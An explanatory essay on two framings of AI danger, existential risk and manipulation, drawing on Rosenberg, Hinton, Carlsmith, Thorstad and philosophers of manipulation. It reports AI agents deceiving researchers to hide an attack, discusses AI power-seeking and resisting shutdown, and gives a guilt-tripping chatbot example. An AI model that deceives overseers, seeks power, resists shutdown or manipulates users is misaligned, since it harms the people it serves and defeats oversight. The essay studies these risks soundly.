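# Existential Risk and Manipulation as Two Categories of AI Danger

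## Where the two-category framing comes from and what it claims

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) sort its dangers into two categories, existential risk and manipulation. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. This two-category framing appears in opinion articles, interviews and policy papers, often when the writer argues that one danger deserves attention before the other.

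Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who founded the company Unanimous AI, drew the contrast explicitly in *The profound danger of conversational AI*, published by the technology news site VentureBeat on 4 February 2023. He begins with what researchers call the "control problem", the possibility that an AI far smarter than people might emerge and that people might quickly lose control of it. Rosenberg accepts this as a valid concern but doubts that it is the greatest threat to society. He cites a survey of more than 700 AI experts, most of whom expected human-level machine intelligence to be at least 30 years away. He contrasts this with a "manipulation problem" that existing technology already makes possible. Companies, governments or "rogue despots" could use AI to influence whole populations by conversing with people one at a time.

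Rosenberg compares propaganda on social media to buckshot sprayed at flocks of birds, and a conversational system to a heat-seeking missile, because the system could draw on a profile of the individual, read the person's reactions and adjust its pitch during the conversation. He had already applied for a patent on conversational advertising in 2005. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023), a workshop paper from April of that year, presents the same idea in engineering terms, as a feedback loop around the user, and does not mention superintelligence. His account of manipulation can therefore stand without the contrast with superintelligence, which he uses in the VentureBeat article to support his case that regulators should turn to manipulation first.

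### The basic terms

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, made the problem urgent for Rosenberg. Developers train one by having a neural network, a web of simulated connections that loosely imitates the brain, predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. After each guess, the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections to make the correct word more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping develop neural networks, offered a rough model of how people learn in a June 2025 podcast interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Someone who hears "fish and" expects "chips" and learns little when the word comes, but "fish and cucumber" is a surprise, so the listener's brain adjusts more. A language model's training follows the same pattern. Further training turns the word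 predictor into a chatbot. Many current systems also work as agents, carrying out tasks with many steps, such as running programs or using websites.

Engineers write the program that tells a neural network how to learn, as Hinton explains in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), and the network then extracts its structure from the data. Because no programmer writes the network's behaviour line by line, its makers cannot simply read the program to learn what it will do in a new situation.

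A superintelligence would be an AI much smarter than people at almost everything, not just at a single task like chess, where computers overtook people long ago. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described the problem of control as keeping power, "forever", over entities that will eventually be more powerful than people. If people failed at this and lost control over the future to AI systems, that would be an AI takeover.

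Misuse is harm that a person causes by directing an AI system to harmful ends. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported remarks by Hinton that illustrate both. A bad actor such as Vladimir Putin could misuse an AI by giving it nefarious goals. A misaligned agent asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. Hinton added that a smart system would probably understand that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in, but he still worried about subgoals, the intermediate steps that a system works out for itself. Finding a taxi, for example, is a subgoal of getting to the airport. Gaining more power is a useful subgoal for almost any task, so a system with a reasonable assignment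 might try to do it.

In these terms, Rosenberg's manipulation problem is a form of misuse, and his control problem is an extreme outcome of misalignment. But the two pairs of terms do not match exactly. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus is misusing AI without manipulating anyone, and a bad enough virus could cause an existential catastrophe.

### The same division with opposite priorities

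About three months after Rosenberg's article appeared, Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. In Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, an interview broadcast on the American programme PBS NewsHour on 5 May 2023, he listed fake news, polarisation, lost jobs, bias and discrimination among the dangers. He said that many other people were talking about those, and that he wanted to talk about superintelligent AI taking over control from people.

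Hinton's interviewer, Geoff Bennett, raised the objection that such warnings distract from immediate harms like misinformation and fraud. Hinton replied that he did not want to distract from those problems and that people should work on them too. He added takeover to the list because he thought governments could cooperate on it. Machines taking over would threaten the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, much as a global nuclear war would have, and rival states did work together to make nuclear war less likely.

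Hinton has kept to this division since. In the Nobel interview of December 2024, he separated short-term risks, where people are still in charge but misuse AI, from the longer-term risk of AI taking over. He told Bartlett that there are "two completely different kinds of risk" and classed most risks, including all the short-term ones, as misuse. He listed manipulation as one of several forms of misuse. He said that someone who wanted to corrupt an election could collect personal data on voters and send each one a message they would find convincing, such as one telling them not to vote. In the Nobel interview he called the short-term risks very important and very urgent, but he told Bartlett that he talks mainly about takeover because so many people ask whether that risk is real.

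Rosenberg and Hinton thus divide the dangers of AI in roughly the same way, but they emphasize different categories, and each presents his own as the one others neglect. In *Worried About AI?*, an article for the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, Rosenberg complained that regulators were overlooking conversational AI, while Hinton thought plenty of people were already speaking about the everyday dangers. Both may have been right about the audiences they had in mind. Which danger should take priority depends on more than the division itself, including how soon each will arrive, how much harm it could do, how many people already work on it, and whether more work would help.

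Rosenberg's premise about timing looks weaker now than it did in 2023, and it was questionable even then, because a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive does not establish how long it takes to prepare for it. The premise was also hard to reconcile with his own views. In VentureBeat's *Snoop Dogg, sentient AI and the Arrival Mind Paradox*, Rosenberg recalled warning in 2016 that superintelligence could arrive by 2030, and said he had only grown more concerned since. In December 2024, Hinton guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people arriving in four to 19 years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that by November 2026, speakers at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto were warning about AI outsmarting human control on a timescale of about three years.

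Some misalignment has also already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw. Ma reports Hinton as saying that they worked out how to collaborate and then deceived the human researchers to hide what they had done. The attack was far from a takeover, but it makes it hard to treat control of AI systems as a problem for the 2050s. A writer who wants to put manipulation first now needs an argument that doesn't depend on loss of control being remote.

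The claim that AI can already manipulate people never depended on when superintelligence arrives, so it can be argued without the comparison. Rosenberg (2026) made his case again that way in January 2026. *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* describes AI assistants in glasses, pendants and earbuds that see and hear what the wearer does and can steer them with a friendly voice.

Hinton's priority has not simply followed his probability estimates either. He told Bartlett that he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, and called the figure a gut feeling. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him in October 2026 as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. Even a small chance of losing everything can justify great concern, so a large change in his estimate need not reverse the ranking.

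### Three claims inside the framing

People who use the two-category framing seldom say how separate they think the two dangers are. They may mean a claim about definitions, causes or policy, and evidence that bears on one of these claims may not bear on the others.

The distinctness claim is that no danger belongs to both categories, so a single danger that is both a case of manipulation and an existential risk would refute it. Hinton's "completely different" kinds are misuse and takeover, and manipulation can occur in either, so his wording supports the claim less than it seems to. In the 2023 interview he described an AI that has read Machiavelli and manipulates people into giving it more power, which places manipulation inside the takeover scenario. Rosenberg separates the categories even less sharply, introducing manipulation as "a different type of control problem", which suggests that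 both are control problems.

The independence claim is that more or less of one danger leaves the probability of the other unchanged. It is a claim about cause and effect, and a simple correlation could mislead anyone who tried to test it. More capable AI might make both manipulation and takeover more likely without either affecting the other. A fair test has to compare worlds where AI is equally capable. Write *E* for an existential catastrophe, *M* for widespread manipulation by means of AI and *C* for the level of AI capability. If the independence claim is true, and if nothing besides capability drives both dangers, then

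P(*E* | *M*, *C*) = P(*E* | not *M*, *C*).

If the two dangers were independent, then at a given level of capability, a society full of AI manipulation would be exactly as likely to suffer an existential catastrophe as a society without it. The same would have to hold in the other direction. Two dangers can be distinct without being independent, because one can make the other more likely. When Bartlett asked whether risks might combine, Hinton agreed that they could in a great many ways, and gave the example of a superintelligence that decides to get rid of people and uses an engineered virus to do it.

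The separate-treatment claim is that people should rank, regulate or explain the two dangers separately, or fund separate work on each. This claim matters most in practice, and it is the one Rosenberg's article comes closest to making when he asks which threat is greatest and tells regulators where to focus. Because it is about what people should do, whether it is right depends on costs, skills and institutions as well as on the nature of the dangers.

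Treating two problems separately can make sense even when distinctness and independence both fail, as with drink-driving. A drunk driver is both an alcohol problem and a road-safety problem, and heavier drinking in a town makes crashes more likely. Yet the town may reasonably use separate budgets to pay a clinic to treat alcoholism and an engineer to redesign dangerous junctions, because the two jobs require different training and the town would judge them by different results. It does need to make someone responsible for roadside breath tests, which each department might otherwise leave to the other. Conversely, two unrelated dangers may belong in one programme if the same inspection would catch both.

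If an AI could manipulate its way to power, there is reason to doubt the distinctness claim, and perhaps the independence claim. Refuting the separate-treatment claim would also require showing that dividing the work leads to worse decisions than combining it.

### A recurring way of speaking

The framing has no founding text or agreed definition, and the same author may change one half of it from one article to the next. Rosenberg keeps manipulation as one category and varies the other. In VentureBeat's *Why generative AI is more dangerous than you think*, he argues that interactive manipulation is more urgent than lost jobs, fake content or machines with a will of their own, though he calls the last a "genuine long-term risk". By January 2026 he was mainly contrasting manipulation with fake articles and deepfake videos. Hinton instead keeps takeover as one category and includes more or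 fewer dangers in the other depending on the occasion.

Many authors contrast existential risk with the social risks of AI in general, not just manipulation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on "more urgent AI risks", but insists that they also understand the existential threat. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence, and the organisation concentrates its own work on present and near-future problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has often disagreed with Hinton about the technology, declined to choose between the two kinds of risk. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, he welcomed his and Hinton's new agreement that AI poses serious risks in both the short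 and the long term. The same broad contrast was at issue in September 2026, when Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* attacked talk of an AI apocalypse.

An argument about social risks in general may not apply to manipulation. For example, Hinton worries less than others about bias because engineers can freeze an AI system and measure how it discriminates, which they cannot do with a parole board. That is a reason for optimism about parole decisions, but much less so about a chatbot that adapts to each person it talks to, because the harm depends on the listener as well as the system.

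Rosenberg's January 2026 essay raises a difficulty for Hinton's version of the division, which depends on whether people are still in charge. When someone takes advice from an AI assistant all day, Rosenberg writes, it may be unclear whether the user, the AI agent or the company that deployed it is steering, and it may be a mixture of all three. An observer who cannot tell whose aims the assistant is serving will also struggle to say whether harmful advice is misuse or misalignment.

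## What counts as an existential risk from AI

Philosophers define an existential risk by its outcome, regardless of its cause. If an AI assistant's advice led to the end of humanity, that would be an existential catastrophe whether the assistant was serving its user, a company or some aim of its own. Deciding which outcomes are bad enough to count is harder. On the survival reading, only human extinction counts, while on the potential reading it is enough that humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have held, even if everyone survives.

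### The definitions

Most later authors start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded this to cover two threats, the "premature extinction" of such life and a severe, lasting loss of its ability to develop in desirable ways.

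The word "premature" matters because physics will eventually end humanity. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction would not be a catastrophe in any useful sense if humanity had lasted as long as thermodynamics allows. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes whatever people might evolve into, so the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe either.

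In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. "Humanity" here includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create, according to a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Ord sorts the catastrophes by the future in which humanity gets stuck: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

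Scholars rarely defend the survival reading. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021), Vold and Harris found only one author who used it, though they noted that two other works called it the most common definition. Recent work on AI mostly follows the potential reading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even a slow loss of human influence could be an existential catastrophe.

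### Scope and severity

Bostrom arrived at his definition by grading risks on how many people they affect and how badly. His 2002 grid had three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

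In 2013 Bostrom renamed "intensity" to "severity" and gave it three levels: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing harm causes death or permanently and drastically reduces quality of life. He also added two categories of scope, "trans-generational" for risks that affect many generations and "pan-generational" for risks that affect all or almost all future generations. An existential risk is both crushing and pan-generational.

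The philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the usual reason for setting the bar so high. He compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Most people, he thought, see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was far greater, because the survivors of the first war could have descendants for a billion years. Bostrom put a number on the loss. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the total is

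10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives.

This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, regardless of when people live or whether they already exist. Greaves notes that on some views in population ethics, failing to bring future people into existence is not an enormous loss. Someone who holds such a view can still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, because people will exist and suffer under it.

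### Four test cases

| Case | Survival reading | Potential reading |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies this century | Existential | Existential |
| A disaster kills a billion people, but humanity recovers | Not existential | Not existential |
| A dictatorship rules the whole world permanently | Not existential | Existential |
| People live on, but a ruler or an AI system permanently controls their beliefs | Not existential | Existential |

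A disaster that killed a billion people, about one person in eight, would kill far more than both world wars together. It would be a catastrophic risk but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation. If civilisation never recovered, which Bostrom calls "unrecovered collapse", the disaster would be existential under the definition based on humanity's potential. Nobody could be sure on the day of the disaster whether civilisation would recover.

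Whether a dictatorship counts as an existential risk also depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. But he classed a stable, repressive world government as existential, and suggested that a small group could form one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

No dictatorship is certain to last, however, and Greaves shows that this causes trouble for the word "potential". She imagines a global regime with a 1% chance of falling. If humanity's potential is the best future still possible, the regime has not reduced it at all, because the good future remains possible. She therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth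 5. The expected value after the takeover is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

Suppose a regime with a small chance of falling removes about 94% of the expected value of humanity's future, although the best possible future is still worth 100. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) keeps the older sense of potential, so it treats humanity's potential as intact in such a case. It still recognizes the danger, but covers it with a broader term, "grand challenge", instead of "existential risk". Greaves's definition, which is based on expected value, is more useful here because under the older one a tiny chance of escape would stop almost any dictatorship from counting as an existential risk.

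Bostrom came close to the case of controlled beliefs in 2002, when he imagined a world government that used surveillance or mind-control technology to prevent revolts. He compared it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are comfortable and mostly content. This case is harder to classify than a world of prison camps, because it is not obvious that the quality of life of contented people has fallen drastically. Someone who thinks only contentment matters could deny that anything terrible has happened.

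In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that people do not yet know which futures are best, so they need to keep the ability to recognise what is valuable and to change course. People whose beliefs someone else controls have lost that ability, and if the control is permanent, they cannot correct the controller's mistakes. To be an existential risk, the control would have to be broad as well as permanent, because a population that could never stop believing one false story about its history might still build an excellent future.

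### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the case for an AI takeover into steps and gave a probability for each. Each probability assumes that the steps above it in the table are true. The paper focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could do with power over people. These systems appear in the table as "strategic agents".

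| What Carlsmith expects by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
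| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Doubts about whether anyone can build strategic agents, or would want to, are much weaker than they were in 2021 because many AI systems now work as agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expects people to keep building more agentic systems because such systems can replace human labour. Carlsmith questioned the incentive to build strategic agents because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without any one of them planning strategically.

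**Would misaligned agents seek power?** Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for Hinton's point that power is a useful subgoal for almost any task. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Carlsmith's argument needs a much stronger claim. Power may help an agent reach its goals, but the agent may have other goals that stop it from seeking power. Even an agent that does seek power may not want enough of it to disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

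Thorstad accepts that training often produces unintended goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks examples like this come from simple systems, and that language models understand human wishes far better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why.

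GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the request, but weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do. Carlsmith observes that a machine built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even after it learned what people mean by "good". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developers train AI systems in increasingly complex strategic behaviour, whether or not the systems are conscious. Hinton says the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hid their actions from researchers, so good answers in a test are not enough. But Thorstad is right that no known failure comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity.

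Some authors try to show by counting that most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued that misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, partly on the ground that most possible goals leave no place for humans. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues made one version of the counting argument precise. Thorstad presents their measure of the power an agent has in a state *s* as

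Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the highest total reward the agent could obtain starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. An agent thus has more power in states from which it can do well under many different goals.

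A simplified example shows why shutdown seems unattractive for an agent. Suppose the agent must settle in one of five states, one of which is shutdown, and each state gets a different reward at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in five. The other four times, the agent does better if it keeps running.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. With 96 dream states and four others, the highest reward would be in Dreamland 96% of the time. If the counting argument works, developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same, then the number of states does not show that it would resist shutdown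 either.

Tarsney had already replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by giving the agent random preferences over final outcomes, and finds that power is useful to most such agents. But an observer who does not know an agent's goals often cannot tell which option would give it more power, so the result may predict little. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because that much power would let the agent bring about whatever outcome it wants.

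Tarsney's result makes the worry most serious for the most capable systems, where analogies with ordinary human restraint are least reassuring. But developers do not choose an agent's goals at random, so the likelihood of dangerous power-seeking depends mainly on how reliably training makes agents care about people. Tarsney is unsure whether training them to do so will be difficult.

Power-seeking AI could do great damage without disempowering humanity. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of the loss of all human power. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to prompt recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. Those corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly, if cautious developers lose business to reckless ones, or if misaligned systems behave well until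 people can no longer stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that human evaluators cannot penalise bad behaviour they can no longer notice or understand.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe even against a misaligned and far stronger AI. It begins with a world in which people can still punish the AI, then gradually weakens their position. In one case, the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with rival AIs for what humans produce. In the bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that benefits from human work has a reason to keep people alive and productive, though perhaps only until machines can do the work more cheaply. Until then, this incentive protects people better against extinction than against disempowerment, because the AI could keep them productive without giving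 them any say over their future.

Carlsmith's 95% estimate that disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends on the potential reading. On the survival reading, he would need to estimate whether disempowerment leads to extinction, which he does not do. Thorstad lists several ways to reject the step even on the potential reading, including the idea that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith replies that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them.

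*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that solving the alignment problem could create a different danger. An AI that reliably did what its controllers wanted could give a few people unparalleled power, and the paper expresses doubt that anyone could be trusted with it. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes that danger because it covers only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking.

### Probability estimates

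Carlsmith calls his figure unstable. When he entered low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Other estimates come from different methods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts debated with superforecasters, who are forecasters with unusually accurate records. For the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000. In September 2026, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reported a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

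| Source and date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster from any cause | No fixed date | At least 25% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| Tournament, median AI expert, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
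| Hinton, June 2025 | AI wipes people out | No fixed date | 10 to 20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, October 2026 | AI "will destroy us" | No fixed date | 1% |

Hubinger's estimate conflicts with both tournament medians, because if AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, the chance by 2100 must also be more than 10%. But the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of the forecasters may have changed their minds since.

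Carlsmith's estimate cannot be ranked against the tournament's in the same way because it includes futures in which people survive without power, excludes extinction by terrorists who use AI to design a virus, and covers a period that ends 30 years earlier. Someone could consistently accept his 10% and put the chance of extinction at 1%. Bostrom's figure is broader still, since it includes nuclear war and asteroids. Hinton's two figures have no deadline, and "destroy us" could mean extinction or something less.

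The estimates were also reached in different ways. Hinton called his 10 to 20% a gut feeling, while Carlsmith multiplied his estimates of six probabilities and warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a more modest conclusion from Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023. She thought it gave little support for being nearly certain either that power-seeking AI is a grave existential danger or that the danger does not exist.

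## What counts as manipulation

Most philosophers define manipulation by its method, whereas existential risk is defined by its outcome. A salesman who tricks a customer into buying a car has manipulated her even if the car suits her. The usual short definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. This leaves open whether manipulation has to be hidden and whether anyone has to intend it, and both questions matter a great deal for AI.

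### Related forms of influence

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to agree to an operation. She could use rational persuasion, explaining the evidence and leaving him to judge it. She could coerce him by refusing to treat him at all unless he agrees, which leaves him only one acceptable choice. Coercion leaves his reasoning intact and works because he understands the threat. She could deceive him by saying that his tumour is growing when she believes it is not. Or she could nudge him by changing how the choice looks without removing any options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) cites some evidence suggesting that patients choose an operation more often when the doctor quotes a 90% survival rate than when she quotes a 10% fatality rate.

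Persuasion in the broad sense is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, so it includes both manipulation and rational persuasion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2026) both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. But a manipulator can also say only true things. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

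Nudges are harder to classify, and philosophers have not agreed on which ones are manipulative. A doctor has to frame the odds somehow, so her defenders may say that she does nothing wrong by choosing the more persuasive framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

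Defining manipulation as any influence between rational persuasion and coercion would be far too broad. People who dress up for a job interview are trying to make an impression that has little to do with evidence, and smokers may learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, but few people would call either one manipulation.

### Trickery and pressure

The short definition includes influence that undermines reasoning as well as influence that bypasses it, because very little manipulation literally bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would clearly do so if it worked as well as people imagine, but the victim of a guilt trip still thinks about the decision, often at length.

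In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that manipulators try to undermine people by making them fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. In Shakespeare's play, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified suspicions. Noggle judged the ideals by what the manipulator believes, so a man who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory and frightens his friends with it would not be manipulating them. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which is easier to apply to a chatbot because an observer can check whether a statement is misleading without having to decide whether the chatbot believes anything.

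Trickery doesn't explain why many people would call nagging manipulative. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times isn't fooling anyone. In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Othello's mistake is believing Iago, and the nagged parent's is buying the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But pressure may not always work by making people act against their own judgement, and some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a single definition.

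### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It counts an influence as covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This neatly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open.

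Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that the boundary is in the wrong place. One of his counterexamples is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who does not plan to have children. As she nears 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she sees them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that people who see what is happening have been either persuaded or coerced. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when someone knows about an influence and accepts it, and coercion when they know about it but don't accept it. Zaire fits neither description well, because she never accepted the influence and the advertisements left all her options open.

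Klenk's second objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about Zaire, is that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, whether it occurs depends on whether the victim notices. A car salesman might play on a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car. On that view, the salesman isn't manipulating a buyer who sees through the trick, although he has done exactly the same thing. Victims could also prevent manipulation by being more alert, which puts some of the blame on them. A defender could say instead that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence. That answers the salesman case but not the Zaire case, because the advertisers didn't hide what they wanted.

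Klenk's argument is stronger, and it matters for AI. Telling people that a chatbot works for a seller would make its influence less hidden and might help them resist it, but the chatbot could still manipulate them.

Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they have for doing so. Even if the car is an excellent choice for the buyer, the salesman manipulates him if he would have used the line about colleagues whether or not it showed the buyer that the car was a good choice. The definition is broad, and Klenk accepts that under it many parents manipulate their small children, often with good justification.

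### Whether anyone has to intend it

*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer, because it requires someone who intentionally changes another person's attitudes. That requirement is hard to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries layouts and notifications and keeps the ones that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm could settle on tricks that no designer chose, but that anyone would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them deliberately.

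One response is that nothing without a mind can manipulate, and another is that manipulation never required intention. Some philosophers take positions in between, saying that software manipulates in a looser sense or blaming designers who took too little care. Even when people manipulate, they may not need to intend very much. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator only has to aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. By that standard, a developer who rewards a chatbot for sales and never checks how it makes them looks much like a manipulator.

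However, a definition that drops intention altogether would also cover a chatbot that undermines someone's reasoning with a single misleading sentence produced by chance, and it seems odd to call this manipulation. As a compromise, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system has intent if people can understand its behaviour as part of reasoning or planning about how to reach some objective. They add that they are not making a claim about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

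### Four axes and one conversation

Carroll and colleagues describe possible cases of manipulation along four axes: intent, incentives, covertness and harm. For example, a woman might ask a fitness app's chatbot to cancel her subscription. The chatbot replies that most people who quit at this point regain the weight, and asks whether she wants to let her children down, so she keeps the subscription.

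**Incentives.** A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. If the developer trained the chatbot on renewals, its reward depends on the user's state of mind:

reply → guilt → renewal → reward.

Researchers can draw such chains as causal influence diagrams. When a path from the system's actions to its reward passes through the user's feelings, the system has an incentive to change those feelings. It may not act on that incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to learn that making users feel guilty increases its reward. A system can also manipulate users without this kind of incentive, since a language model can imitate manipulative passages in novels and on the internet.

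The developer could test for intent by repeating the conversation with users who don't respond to guilt. If the chatbot switches to whatever does keep them subscribed, its behaviour looks like planning. If it produces the line about children every time, it may only be repeating a pattern from its training data.

**Covertness.** The woman knows she is talking to the company's chatbot, but she may not know that the company trained it to prevent cancellations, or why her children came up. It is unclear how much of this she would have to be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. Asking her afterwards whether the chatbot tried to change her mind is an unreliable test, because the question itself might lead her to say yes.

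**Harm.** Under one proposal, the reply harmed her if she would have been better off overall without it. She would have saved money but might have stopped exercising. The answer also depends on whether the reply is compared with a chatbot that cancelled at once, one that gave neutral advice, or no chatbot at all.

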